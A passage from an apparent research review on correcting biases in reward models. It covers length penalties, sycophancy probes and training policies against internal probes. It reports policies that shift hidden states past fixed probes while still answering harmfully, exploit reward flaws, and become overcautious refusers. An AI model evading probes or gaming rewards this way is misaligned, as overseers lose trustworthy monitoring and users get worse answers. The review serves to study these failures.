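The data are hard to get because developers can't measure true quality directly and need an independent stand-in, such as factual accuracy or human ratings. They also need a list of attributes to check, and a correction that passes checks on length, confidence and sycophancy could still have shifted the policy towards heavier formatting. Averages can also miss changes, since a policy that becomes overconfident on half the prompts and underconfident on the other half may have the same mean confidence as before. Lamparth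 and colleagues recommend testing a correction with best-of-N sampling or a short training run, on at least two different starting policies.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the 8-billion-parameter Skywork Llama model of the second generation. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several responses to a prompt (four here) and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The reward was

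r − λ × (number of tokens) / 100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran 600 training steps with four random seeds for each value, twelve runs in total. Afterwards they asked each policy 1,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and had it state the probability that its answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers. The averages, with 95% intervals where they matter most, were:

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
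|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| AUROC of confidence for correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

With the penalty at λ = 8, the policy wrote shorter responses, stated slightly more confidence and got far more trivia questions wrong. Its confidence also became less predictive of whether an answer was right. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't fall, which is evidence against a general loss of ability. The share of correct answers that the policy abandoned when a user questioned them did not change significantly.

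Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution, with confidence replacing length. However, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. They suggest that the penalty removed hedging, which adds words and which reward models already score lower. This is plausible given the penalties for hedging that Fein and colleagues measured, but Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the policy's more confident responses earned higher scores at a given length.

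The team also did not count refusals, which would lower measured accuracy even if the policy had lost no knowledge. They consider refusals an unlikely explanation because the judge compared the policy's replies with reference answers, but a refusal would fail that comparison too. The wide interval for accuracy at λ = 8 indicates that the four runs differed considerably.

Training without a length penalty increased the average response from 192 tokens to 204. A penalty of λ = 4 roughly cancelled this increase, bringing the average to 188, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the threshold of statistical significance. Clear harm appeared only at λ = 8, where responses became much shorter than before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a strong length penalty can damage something else, but weaker evidence that a penalty just strong enough to correct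 the length bias would do so.

Two other results make substitution more believable. Miao and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, applied the same kind of penalty to three other language models with a different reward model. Response quality still declined late in training, and the policies became overcautious and refused too much, although Miao and colleagues showed this only through examples. Zifan Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the same Skywork model with rewrites that kept length constant. The model rewarded 10 of 17 suspected attributes that a judge model disliked, including triple spaces between words and made-up quotations. A policy that can no longer gain from length would have other flaws to exploit, though the audit did not test whether policies learn to do so.

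### Published corrections and the missing measurements

Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined the two length corrections that the previous section compared under best-of-64 sampling. The results for mathematics questions show most clearly how subtracting the pooled trend can backfire. The numbers are average correlations within prompts:

| Reward model | Original | Direction removed | Trend subtracted |
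|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.297 | −0.005 | 0.015 |
| AllenAI Llama | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.146 |
| Skywork Llama | 0.022 | −0.007 | 0.112 |
| Skywork Qwen, 8 billion | −0.005 | −0.008 | 0.134 |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6 billion | −0.024 | −0.013 | 0.074 |

Four models that had almost no length preference in mathematics gained one from the correction, probably because hard problems have longer solutions and lower scores. The pooled trend of score against length would then slope downwards, and subtracting it would reward longer answers. With the AllenAI model, the accuracy of the chosen answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

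Removing a direction avoided this error but failed on everyday instructions with the AllenAI model. The team did not measure confidence or other attributes in the chosen answers, so they could not tell whether the failures were substitution or overcorrection.

They then surveyed 30 papers that propose or test corrections for biases in preference learning. In five, including the two whose corrections they had retested, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve measured an improvement in the policy's own responses but did not report a stated set of other spurious attributes. The remaining thirteen did not measure the change in the policy's true quality. None of the 30 measured the confidence of a trained policy's responses, although a length correction is especially likely to affect it.

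The survey shows that success on an audit, which is what most regressions and probes provide, has rarely come with the measurements needed to rule out substitution. Many of the corrections may still have worked, and Lamparth and colleagues introduced this standard of evidence themselves.

### A sycophancy probe under selection

An early test of an internal probe under optimisation comes from Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They fitted a probe to a reward model's hidden states to separate sycophantic from non-sycophantic responses, then subtracted its output S from the score:

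corrected score = r − λS.

The training data came from four datasets. For the two with multiple-choice questions, the probe read the hidden state at the answer. For the two with open-ended questions, it read the hidden state averaged over all the response's tokens. The main experiment used UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers chose λ so that, among 32 answers about the same poem, the penalty typically varied three quarters as much as the original score.

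A chat model, OpenChat-3.5, gave feedback on each of 300 poems three times, once with no opinion from the user, once after the user said they liked the poem and once after the user said they disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether the feedback given after each opinion was more positive than the neutral version. The "positivity gap" is the percentage of poems that got more positive feedback when the user said they liked them, minus the percentage that did when the user said they disliked them. The gap is zero if the user's opinion makes no difference, and 100 percentage points if feedback is always more positive than the neutral version after the user claims to like a poem and never after they claim to dislike it.

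Papadatos and Freedman selected answers by best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32. As N increased, feedback on poems became more dependent on the user's opinion under the original reward, but less dependent under the corrected reward, which penalised high probe readings. A meaningless penalty might have slowed the increase by diluting the original score, but it probably would not have reversed it. The probe had therefore detected something that transferred from its training questions to feedback on poems.

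The result leaves open whether the probe measures only sycophancy. A poem has no correct verdict, so the test can't show whether the penalty would also discourage agreement with a user who is right, which was the main drawback when Fein and colleagues removed their agreement direction. Papadatos and Freedman checked whether the probe was responding to something other than sycophancy by plotting its output for each token of a response, but they present only one example, an answer about staying true to one's values. They left the penalty's effect on overall performance for future work.

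The experiment also put little optimisation pressure on the probe. Best-of-32 sampling only chooses among answers that OpenChat already produces, and it does not change the model. Reinforcement learning can make an extremely rare response common. If such a response is sycophantic but has a low probe reading, training could reinforce it, whereas a sample of 32 would almost certainly not include it.

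### Training a policy on a probe

More recent experiments have trained policies directly on probe readings, and the results depend on which model's hidden states the probes read. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the probes read the policy's own hidden states, and training adjusted the policy to lower the readings. When the probes stayed fixed, the readings soon reached the target, but the models still gave harmful answers. Training had moved the hidden states across the probes' boundary without changing the policy's behaviour enough. Newly fitted probes could still detect the concept, so the information remained, but in a form the old probes no longer read correctly.

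Refitting the probes after every update worked much better. A separate experiment on honesty used one linear probe per layer, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on a test of lying under pressure improved from 0.47 to 0.63. A new probe fitted after training detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.99 before.

A probe on a separate reward model is harder to evade in this way. The policy can change the reward model's hidden states only through the text it writes, so it has to find text that misleads the probe. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement by training Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own false claims, with rewards from probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The arrangement differed in having no preference-trained reward model, and its probes were more complex than linear probes because they used attention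 to combine information from many tokens.

One pair of probes found factual claims in the policy's answers and flagged those that were probably false. The policy then wrote a short passage maintaining, retracting or correcting each flagged claim. A second pair of probes estimated whether a retraction or correction had succeeded. The reward multiplied this estimate by ratings of legibility and relevance from the original model, which made it harder to get a high reward with nonsense that the probes scored highly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, supplied the labels for fitting the probes and graded the final results.

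The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of that came from the policy making fewer false claims unaided. Another 13 came from successful retractions and corrections, and 35 came from inserting those retractions and corrections while the policy was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The original model also improved substantially when the probes flagged its claims and it corrected them, so the 58% can't all be credited to training on the probes.

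Gemini graded the retractions and corrections, and their success rate rose during training, which is better evidence that the probes are valid. If the policy had only learned to mislead the probes, Gemini's grades should have stagnated or fallen. This check is limited because the probes' labels also came from Gemini, so a policy that learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes would improve on both measures. Prasad and colleagues manually reviewed some of the grades to guard against that.

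They also ran the reward probes on the trained policy's own hidden states instead of the frozen model's. Choosing the best of 32 attempts with either version gave nearly the same success rates, though they ran this comparison with only one seed. Training had apparently not changed the hidden states in a way that spoiled the probes. The reward never depended on those hidden states, so nothing in the setup directly rewarded such a change.

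The team looked for side effects in the policy's own responses, much as Lamparth and colleagues recommend. The trained policy made almost as many claims per answer as the original model (63.4 without inserted corrections, compared with 63.6), so it did not reduce its false claims just by making fewer claims. Its answers won 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons judged by Gemini. Most benchmark scores hardly changed, though accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. These checks rule out some obvious forms of substitution, but they did not separately measure sycophancy or stated confidence.

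Prasad and colleagues caution that a policy optimised further might still learn to evade the probes. They trained for 360 steps, and the success rate for corrections was still rising at the end, so the experiment did not reach a point where higher probe readings stopped bringing better corrections.
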